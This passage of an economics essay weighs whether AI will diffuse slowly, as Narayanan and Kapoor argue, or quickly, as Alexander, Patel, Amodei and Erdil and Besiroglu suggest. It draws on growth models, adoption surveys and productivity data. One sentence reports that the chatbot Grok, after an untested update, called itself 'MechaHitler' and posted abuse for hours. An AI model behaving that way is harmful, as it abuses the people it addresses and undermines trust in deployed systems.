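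Nobody records the value of redesigned procedures directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If a company buys a million dollars' worth of computers and its market value rises by several million, they treat the difference as the value of the accompanying training and new procedures. With this correction, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures were still understating growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, more than four decades after the first microprocessor. The estimate depends on investors valuing companies sensibly, and share prices can also rise because a company has little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

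The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI when productivity figures are flat. But the figures would also be flat if AI were not very useful. Data from inside firms can help distinguish these cases. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted industrial AI early had production disruptions at first and improvements later.

Productivity can also dip because people put in less effort as their AI assistant improves, as in the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026). If the assistant is still unreliable, the lost effort can lower productivity by more than the assistant's help raises it. For some kinds of work, improving the assistant therefore lowers productivity until the assistant passes a threshold, then raises it. A company in this position needs a more reliable assistant, or workers who check it more carefully, and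 waiting for the benefits of reorganisation won't help.

### If AI research became arbitrarily fast

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest claim is that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If an AI company made ten years of progress in a week, its customers would still have to find uses for the new model, try it out and reorganise their work. Medical researchers would still have to run clinical trials, which Narayanan says often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people. He even says that the AI models of 2026 could transform the economy without getting any better, but that removing the obstacles might take a couple of decades.

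This assumes that the obstacles stay about as large when the models improve, which is much more plausible for some obstacles than for others. We can see the difference by imagining an AI system that never makes mistakes.

| Obstacle | Would it slow down a perfectly reliable AI system? |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Yes, because patients' bodies take time to respond |
| Laws that forbid its use or require human approval | Yes, until governments change them |
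| Reorganising a firm | Partly, because AI could plan the changes but people would have to accept them |
| Unwritten knowledge | Partly, depending on how quickly the system learned on the job |
| Checking its work | Hardly, once people trusted it |
| Showing that it is safe | Yes, because people would not know at first that it was reliable |

Even a perfect system would need a lot of testing before people trusted it with dangerous work. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 representative cases without a failure. A software company with a realistic simulation can run that many in an afternoon, but a hospital that has to wait for real patients might need years.

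But developers might quickly improve reliability itself, because it is a property of the AI system. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put this objection to Narayanan in a 2025 conversation published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

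An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 50-step task only about 61 percent of the time. If it learns to catch and fix nine mistakes in ten, its success rate rises to about 95 percent. Developers might not need decades of experience in every industry to make that improvement. Narayanan replied that the gap would probably last a long time, but that it didn't logically have to.

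So part of the strongest claim is well supported. Faster AI research won't make patients respond to a drug sooner, and it won't by itself change a law. But much of the checking that Narayanan counts in the "deliver" layer of software engineering exists because the code may be wrong. If better methods produced reliable agents that learned quickly on the job, those agents would reduce the obstacles at the later stages too. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore also assume that better methods won't soon produce such agents, or that the obstacles such agents can't reduce are enough to cause decades of delay.

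### What would count against the view

One reader of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter asked what could refute the newsletter's view if both slow and fast diffusion, and both small and large harms, can count as normal. The question is fair, given what Narayanan and Kapoor write in the 2025 guide. Their core thesis is that a long chain of causes connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points. They call this "a very weak claim", and many readers find it almost tautological. They also say that news of a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

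Hardly any observation could refute the claim that AI transforms the economy through a chain of products, adoption and adaptation. Even if the transformation took two years, it would still have gone through those stages. The forecast that it will take decades is a separate claim, and could turn out to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor conflate the two claims when they write that anyone who shares their causal picture already accepts the normal-technology thesis. Kokotajlo could accept that picture and still expect each stage to go quickly.

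Narayanan was more specific in his conversation with Cotra. He said it would count against the speed-limit thesis if skills AI learned from games carried over well to open-ended tasks, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations of the real world. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He also said his views would shift a lot if a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he wanted to use it, particularly if developers had overcome the barriers within a year or two.

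In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that the evidence so far fitted the framework well. He said that, for now, an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and working without human supervision. This is a useful test because a single successful product with all three would disprove the claim. Such a product would not settle whether the framework is right, though, because Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving and expects automation to become easier.

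The essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both of these predictions about capability without waiting for economic data. But a failed prediction would mainly weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people can stay in control of AI, and would provide little evidence about how long a hospital takes to reorganise.

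In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Like the exception Narayanan made in his keynote, this admission is sensible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the argument holds however fast AI research goes, because recursive self-improvement is the most obvious way for research to become arbitrarily fast.

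To make their view easier to test, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for evaluating agents, into a warning system that shows when agents pass the capability thresholds for transformative effects. They consider passing these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient. If agents passed the thresholds for legal work and law firms still took decades to reorganise, that would be strong evidence for external speed limits. If most firms instead reorganised within two or three years, the forecast would be wrong, at least for law.

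## Why advanced AI might spread faster than earlier technologies

By one measure, lawyers have taken up AI very quickly. In a 2024 study, the share of legal professionals using it rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. That implies a growth rate, k, of about 2.8 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, which is about twenty times the rate at which American factories electrified. Scott Alexander cited the study in his mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project. He thought they were paying too much attention to cautious institutions.

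### Workers who don't wait for their employers

Narayanan and Kapoor drew much of their evidence from courts, welfare agencies and hospitals. Alexander replied that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to get its managers to agree, pay the vendor, connect the tool to its own systems and train its doctors. Even a bold hospital is fairly careful about those steps. But a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just open a browser. Alexander, a doctor, wrote that he and a growing number of his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the model whether they have missed anything.

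His other figures also date from roughly 2023 to 2025, when models were much weaker than in late 2026. In a study from about 2024, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a Stack Overflow survey of programmers, 62 percent used AI to help them code, and another 14 percent planned to start soon. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was writing 30 percent of the company's code.

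Alexander also doubted that safety worries would slow adoption. In mid-2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their claim was about consequential decisions, and that most questions to Grok don't involve any. Alexander's best counterexample would be the American tariffs of April 2025, because several news outlets suspected that officials had used AI to calculate them. This is weak evidence, since the government denied it.

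The surveys count people who use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that many of them use it very little. Alexander reasonably answered that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Even so, workers who can get advice from AI without their employer's permission can't reorganise the workplace by themselves. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments and liability rules.

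The keenest adopters also may not set the pace for a whole economy. If a tenth of firms double their output per worker, the rest change nothing, and every firm keeps the same number of workers, average output per worker rises by only 10 percent. The effect is much larger if the keen firms grow at the expense of the others, so the argument that they set the pace depends partly on competition.

Alexander's group was less concerned with the average firm than with AI companies, governments and armed forces, the adopters that matter most in its scenario. Alexander conceded that industry faces more barriers, especially where it needs robots or refitted factories. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step that *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026. Alexander did not know much about what the military would do with the technology.

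### AI as a hired worker

Factories had to change before they could make good use of electric motors, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does could use the documents, software and email that offices already have. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that such a system would be easier for firms to bring in than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies had learned there. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. With AI, they could run another copy of a worker that had already performed well.

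Patel quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that artificial general intelligence could do whatever they do. Such a system might also do much of its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records.

AI could pay for itself before a firm redesigns its business around it, which was often not true of electricity. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place saved some of the cost of power. Replacing an employee with AI saves a salary, and most firms spend far more on salaries than on power.

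But the comparison with immigrants has limits. A surgeon who moves abroad usually has to requalify. Firms also hire people into existing jobs, a few at a time, under laws that settle who is responsible for an employee's mistakes. A firm can hire one accountant with hardly any change, but if it took on a thousand AI accountants, it would have to decide who checks their work, who signs the accounts and what the human accountants should do.

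AI had not begun to install itself by 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. The engineers also worked directly with farmers on a system that recommends how to apply pesticide.

The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute now depends on whether AI can do everything a human can. Earlier machines created new jobs for people, but an AI that does everything better would do the new jobs too. This assumes that work eventually goes to whoever does it best. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still expect the change to take decades, so the dispute is also about timing.

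### Missing abilities or slow diffusion

Firms had hired little AI by the end of 2025, even though it seems easy to hire. Patel thought this was because AI wasn't good enough, and he called the usual explanation, that technologies take time to spread, "cope". Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought firms would happily pay AI companies trillions for systems that could do the same work. He put the companies' actual revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. That probably overstated the gap, because Anthropic alone was taking in around $10 billion a year by the start of 2026, but the gap was still very large.

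Patel thought the most important ability was learning on the job. He argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task they do. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that, but Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory may have hundreds of such tasks, which change from day to day. In his own business, models did a passable job of picking clips from his interviews, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee, so he still hired people.

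In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Patel put the argument to Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei agreed that AI could not yet do everything a skilled worker can, but insisted that diffusion was also a real cause of delay. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt such products many months earlier because a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve them first. Its leaders also have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and then explain to managers how 3,000 developers will get access.

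Amodei expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He thought the industry's revenue might reach trillions of dollars one or two years after the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for a vast number of AI systems at the level of Nobel laureates. He could imagine it taking five years, but doubted it would.

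We can't tell from revenue growth which explanation is right, because better models and wider adoption both raise it. Amodei's spending plans are better evidence of what he believes. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. But he said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for that and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less, and said he was less sure how quickly customers would pay for the technology than how quickly it would improve.

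The two explanations both fit slow uptake in 2025, but they imply different things about what comes next.

| Situation | If abilities are missing | If diffusion is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop improving | Their economic effect soon levels off | Their effect keeps growing for years as firms reorganise |
| Developers supply the missing abilities | Firms take up AI very quickly | Firms still need years to make good use of it |
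| New firms start with no old procedures | They also struggle to replace staff with AI | They use AI far more fully than established firms |

If Patel is right, a decade of modest economic effects could end suddenly, and extrapolating from that decade would be a mistake. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the next capability will run into many of the same obstacles as the last. Amodei's position is in between, with a delay of months for today's products and a few years for much stronger AI. The start-ups' head start with Claude Code is evidence that diffusion causes some delay, but a delay of months is much shorter than one of decades.

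Part of this disagreement is about labels. When an AI system can't do a job because it doesn't know a firm's unwritten habits, Patel calls this a missing ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a barrier to diffusion. Both descriptions are accurate, but the important question is whether developers can remove the barrier once, by building AI that learns on the job, or each firm has to remove it separately. Even Patel expected such learning to improve gradually and thought it might take another five to ten years to reach the human level. Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody can settle the question until much more capable systems meet these obstacles.

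### When investment can buy workers

A firm can use the profits from one machine to buy another, but a country can't manufacture adult workers. As it adds machines, it has fewer people to run each one, so each new machine adds less to output. AI that can substitute for people would remove this limit, because the economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend in the same way.

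Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, express this with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, whether human or AI, and K is physical capital such as buildings and machines. A is the level of technology, which they hold constant. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both L and K doubles output. Each year the economy saves a share s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers, which cost c dollars each:

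new AI workers per year = s × f × Y / c

The rest of the savings buys more physical capital. Using American figures for capital and workers, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They call growth at this rate *explosive*, which would double output in less than three years. An economy that saves 20 percent of its output would reach that rate if an AI worker cost about $15,000. This matches their rough estimate of the actual cost, which they base on 2023 hardware prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain does.

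Their threshold implies a formula for the growth rate at other costs, as long as AI workers and machines wear out slowly:

growth rate = 0.3 × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

With a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6 percent a year. The $15,000 figure also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an advanced industrial robot at about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent. But the price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall to a sixteenth after a decade. AI might also speed up research, which this version of the model leaves out. In a second version, AI workers also improve technology, and growth can keep accelerating.

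Physical capital and natural resources could still limit growth. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and has briefly reached 15 percent, so explosive growth would require building at about twice the fastest pace on record. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible with AI's help. They are less worried about land and energy, since buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use.

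The research group Epoch AI, where both of them worked, later built a more elaborate model called *GATE* (2025). It includes tasks that AI can't yet do:

Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

Here F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. α sets how much capital matters, and μ sets how much F matters. T combines all the tasks that workers do. Humans and AI workers can both do the tasks that AI has mastered, but only humans can do the rest. Those remaining tasks are bottlenecks, as in Jones's argument.

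Capital in *GATE* also gets more expensive if the economy builds it quickly. Adding I units to an existing stock of K costs I + aI²/(2K), where a sets the size of the extra cost. If a is 2 and the stock is 100, adding 10 units costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold. With Jones's value of 0.2, the same formula gives a rise of about eighteenfold. The 0.5 figure comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which may be a poor guide to how easily they can substitute one task for another.

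A hundredfold rise would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about 18 years. Over 40 years, it would mean growth of about 12 percent a year, which is faster than China grew during its long boom, even though diffusion over 40 years would be slow.

These models show how growth could become very fast once firms use AI workers freely, but not how long firms would take to do so. In *GATE*, a single planner invests for the benefit of the whole society and can use AI for a task as soon as the AI is capable enough and there are computers to run it, without delays from managers or regulators. Epoch AI acknowledges that it left out competition between firms, the difference between physical and mental work, and rules that could protect occupations such as lawyers and judges. It also held technology outside AI constant, which probably makes its growth estimates too low.

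Erdil and Besiroglu tested what happens when investments take a few years to pay off, and found that growth fell only slightly. But they were modelling delays in building AI workers and machines, which differ from the time a hospital takes to reorganise around them. They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warned against putting much confidence in that figure.

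### Pressure from rivals

AI can spread through an industry even if most firms are slow to change, because faster firms can take their customers. In the earlier example, a tenth of firms double their output per worker. If they cut their prices and expand until they employ half of all workers, average output per worker rises by 50 percent instead of 10 percent, even though the other firms have changed nothing. New firms have an advantage, as they did with electricity, because they have no old factories or procedures to replace.

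Amodei reported that some large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code sooner. He also said that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to keep using tools that only felt productive. His claims are weak evidence on their own because he was selling the product, but it is plausible that competition pushes firms to adopt AI quickly. Competition would have this effect only if AI lowers costs. A firm that replaces its staff with an unreliable agent may lose customers to a rival that waited.

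Rivalry between governments could also make AI hard to restrict. Erdil and Besiroglu expect attempts to restrict AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation, because AI could bring a military advantage as well as great wealth. Countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how England tried to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans.

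The English case is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but much weaker evidence about whether a country will let the technology into its own courts and hospitals. England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines they badly wanted. A medical licensing board that keeps AI from treating patients is protecting people who may not want the technology, and it can punish anyone in its jurisdiction who breaks the rule.

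Licensing rules weaken competition directly. If only a licensed lawyer may represent a client in court, an AI company can't win that business by being cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu give a ban on unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals as an example of an artificial bottleneck, though they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Many public bodies have no competitors even without such rules. An airline unhappy with old air traffic control equipment, for example, can't hire a different controller.

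Licensing only partly protects professions from competition. A licensing board can stop a chatbot from prescribing drugs, but it can't easily stop patients from asking one whether they need to see a doctor, and Alexander noted that Reddit users were already telling each other to skip the visit. Law firms can use AI to draft briefs as long as a lawyer signs them, and can then compete on price. Competition should therefore speed up adoption most in work like software, which customers can buy from almost anyone, and in the unlicensed parts of law and medicine. It will have much less effect in courts, government agencies, and wherever the law requires a human to make the decision.

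## Surveys and national statistics on AI use

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives three figures for the end of 2025. About 18 percent of American firms used AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in their jobs, and 78 percent of the workforce worked for a firm that used AI in some form. People tend to quote whichever figure fits their view of how fast AI is spreading, but the three measure different things and could all be right.

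### Why adoption rates differ

About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ 27 percent of workers. Fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 percent of workers.

Suppose one large firm employs 560 people and 99 small firms employ another 440 between them. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18 percent of firms use AI. But those 18 firms employ about 636 of the 1,000 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is 64 percent. If 60 percent of the people at those firms use AI themselves, the rate among workers is 38 percent.

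Firm size seems to explain only about a quarter of the gap between the real figures, though Allen thinks it explains a considerable share. The 18 percent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which gets about 20,000 responses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the same survey by employment and arrives at 32 percent. The 78 percent is also weighted by employment and comes from a November 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, and something else must account for the other 46.

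The wording of the question probably explains part of this. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A plumber who used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully have said no. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function. Allen's growth figures imply that just under 10 percent of firms said yes in September 2025, so the new wording nearly doubled the rate within a few months. Among manufacturers the rate rose by 159 percent. Most of the jump in a chart that joins the old and new answers therefore comes from the change in wording. Allen suspects that firms still think the question is about fairly substantial use, because the Bureau originally designed it that way.

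Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Employees sometimes use it without telling their managers, so firms underreport it. Senior executives may exaggerate slightly because they feel they ought to be using AI by now.

The order of a survey's questions can change its estimate of AI use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 28 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024. They later changed the order of their questions and revised the earlier results. Their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* now gives 33 percent for the same quarter.

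A survey can count everyone who has used AI or only those who use it regularly. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Half used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). Bick and his colleagues found a similar gap in November 2025, when 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 12 percent had used it every workday of the previous week.

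*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of firms used AI. Its American data come from the same Atlanta survey that produced the 78 percent figure, so the two figures are not independent.

| Who counts as a user | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
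| American firms, weighted by employees (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| American firms, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78% |
| American employees, at some time in the year (Gallup) | February 2026 | 50% |
| American employees, daily or weekly (Gallup) | February 2026 | 28% |
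| American workers, for their jobs (Bick and colleagues) | May 2026 | 45% |
| American adults under 65, for any purpose (Bick and colleagues) | May 2026 | 62% |

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the question stays the same. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the Census Bureau's rate of AI use among firms between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026, very close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

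The share of workers using AI rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that gives a k of about 0.29 a year, roughly twice the rate at which American factories took up electric power. At that speed, adoption would take about 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. But AI went from almost no users to a third of workers in the two years after ChatGPT's release, far faster than this curve allows. Adoption has slowed to a more ordinary pace since those first, easy adopters.

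### Wide but shallow

Forty-five percent of workers use AI, but that figure reveals little about how much of their work involves it. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about particular tasks. A list of 2,000 tasks was too long to read to everyone, so they asked for each person's occupation and showed the ten most important tasks listed for it in a Labor Department database. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, then those for which they regularly used AI. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

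Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but usage passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six and in no task. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the same research, reports that 87 percent of computer and information research scientists used AI, compared with 10 percent of licensed practical nurses and 5 percent of animal caretakers. It also reports that the most assisted task was reading documents for technical information, at 61 percent.

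Economists have often tried to predict AI use in each occupation from "exposure" scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do. The best scores explain about half of the variation between occupations. They predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 percent did, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double the prediction. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capability alone doesn't determine use, though it also shows that some workers find unexpected uses.

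Within most occupations, people differ a lot in how much they use AI, and the scores can't explain why. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. If learning to use AI for one purpose makes the next purpose easier, each person's use should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving. But people who like the technology may both start earlier and use it more, in which case other people's use will grow less with time.

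AI companies have published their own data on what customers type into chatbots, but these data are poor evidence of which jobs AI affects. In one data set, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which the Labor Department lists that task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a grant application are both counted as editing, because the program that classifies the conversations has no information about users' professions.

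Use within firms is shallow too. The Census Bureau's new questions covered 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and customer service (Grundy and Breaux, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, and two-thirds used it only to help workers with tasks, not to take tasks over. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

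*One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports an Epoch AI survey in which 20 percent of employed adults had given AI at least one task that they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Workers said they saved time on 37 percent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53 percent of those in which it did most or all. So people often saved no time, or none that they noticed, even when AI did most of the work.

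### From users to output

In the 2024 paper, Bick and colleagues also estimated generative AI's effect on output. They asked people how many days a week they used it at work, and for how long on those days. Since people answered in ranges, such as 15 to 59 minutes, the estimated share of all American working hours in which AI helped was also a range, from 0.5 to 3.5 percent. They then assumed that AI makes workers 25 percent more productive while they use it, the median result of five randomised experiments.

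If h is the share of hours that AI assists and g is the gain in those hours, average output per hour becomes

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 + g) = 1 + hg

The gain in productivity is therefore h × g. With g at 25 percent, it is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 percent at the lower bound and 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 percent at the upper one. (A gain of 25 percent in output per hour means doing the same work in 20 percent less time. If AI cut the time by 25 percent, output per hour would rise by 33 percent, so it is worth checking which of the two a study reports.)

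Bick and colleagues warned that the calculation assumes the results of small experiments apply to the whole economy. Experimenters usually choose tasks they expect AI to help with, and workers may spend many of their assisted hours on tasks where it helps less. But workers choose when to use AI and experimental subjects often can't, so the bias could be in either direction.

The estimated share of hours has since risen, partly because the method changed. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives a range of 1 to 7 percent for late 2024, double the original bounds, even though the researchers had found little change in usage between August and November that year. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank used the older, lower range.

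From November 2024, the researchers also asked workers more directly how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without AI. Those who had used it that week saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. With non-users counted as zero, the saving was 1.4 percent of all hours. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) combines this with data on hours and wages in a standard model of production and estimates a 1.1 percent rise in productivity. We would expect this to be smaller than 1.4 percent, because output in such models also depends on buildings and machines, and saving workers' time doesn't produce more of those.

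By the second quarter of 2026, AI was assisting 6.3 percent of working hours, up from 4.1 percent in 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the time saved at 2.2 percent of all hours. If that translates into output at the same rate as before, output is about 1.7 percent higher. The older method gives about 1.6 percent (6.3 × 0.25). These are total gains since ChatGPT's release three and a half years earlier, so AI would have been adding roughly half a percentage point a year.

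Better models don't seem to have changed how much time AI saves in each hour that workers use it. Workers saved about a third of an hour for every hour in which they used AI in both late 2024 and mid-2026, though AI became far more capable in between. Perhaps most people were still using it for the same emails and summaries. But the highest answer the survey allows is "more than 4" extra hours. A programmer whose agents now do an extra week of work gives the same answer as someone who saved an afternoon, so a large gain among a few heavy users would barely show up in the results.

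Saving time also doesn't automatically raise output. A worker who finishes early without the boss knowing may take a longer lunch instead of doing more work. A bottleneck elsewhere in the firm can keep the time saved from increasing what the firm produces.

### Productivity and growth

An extra half a point of productivity growth a year would matter a great deal if it lasted, but it is hard to separate from other influences in national statistics. In February 2026 Ma, in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the country was entering the rising part of the productivity J-curve. The Economist was sceptical. Its article, which The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated productivity growth in 2025 at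 about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. Output grew much faster than employment that year, as it has in nearly a third of all years since 1950.

Workers' own reports suggest AI can explain only a modest part of any surge. Time savings rose from 1.4 percent of work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.0 percent a year later. Even if workers had put every saved minute into extra output, that would have added 0.6 points to growth in 2025. Doubling growth from, say, 1.5 to 3 percent would take more than twice as much.

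Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reached a similar conclusion with data up to about June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually. In *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two particular uses.

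The US national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly by comparing industries. Their main model suggested that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became pervasive.

In *Firm Data on AI*, 89 percent of executives said that AI had had no effect on their sales per employee over three years, and more than 90 percent said it had had none on employment. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found gains. These results can both be true. If one firm in ten gains 10 percent and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 1 percent, and nine in ten executives will truthfully report no effect. An executive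 would also struggle to notice a gain of 1 or 2 percent, because sales per employee change by more than that for many other reasons.

The executives expected more from the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4 percent, output up by 0.8 percent and employment down by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 points a year. This would improve on the weak growth of recent decades, but it is far below the explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's models. Executives know their own businesses well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029, and we'd expect people extrapolating from the tools they have to forecast gradual change.

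AI has also raised output through the building of data centres, which counts as investment and so adds to demand immediately, regardless of how people use AI. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that about 1 percentage point of GDP went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman found that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The total was 0.6 percent after including the extra consumer spending caused by higher share prices.

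Those estimates leave out any gain from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In a growth figure, these gains are easy to confuse with the effect of construction, but the two could move in opposite directions. If investors lost confidence, construction would stop and growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year, even while more firms were learning to use AI well.

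### Jobs

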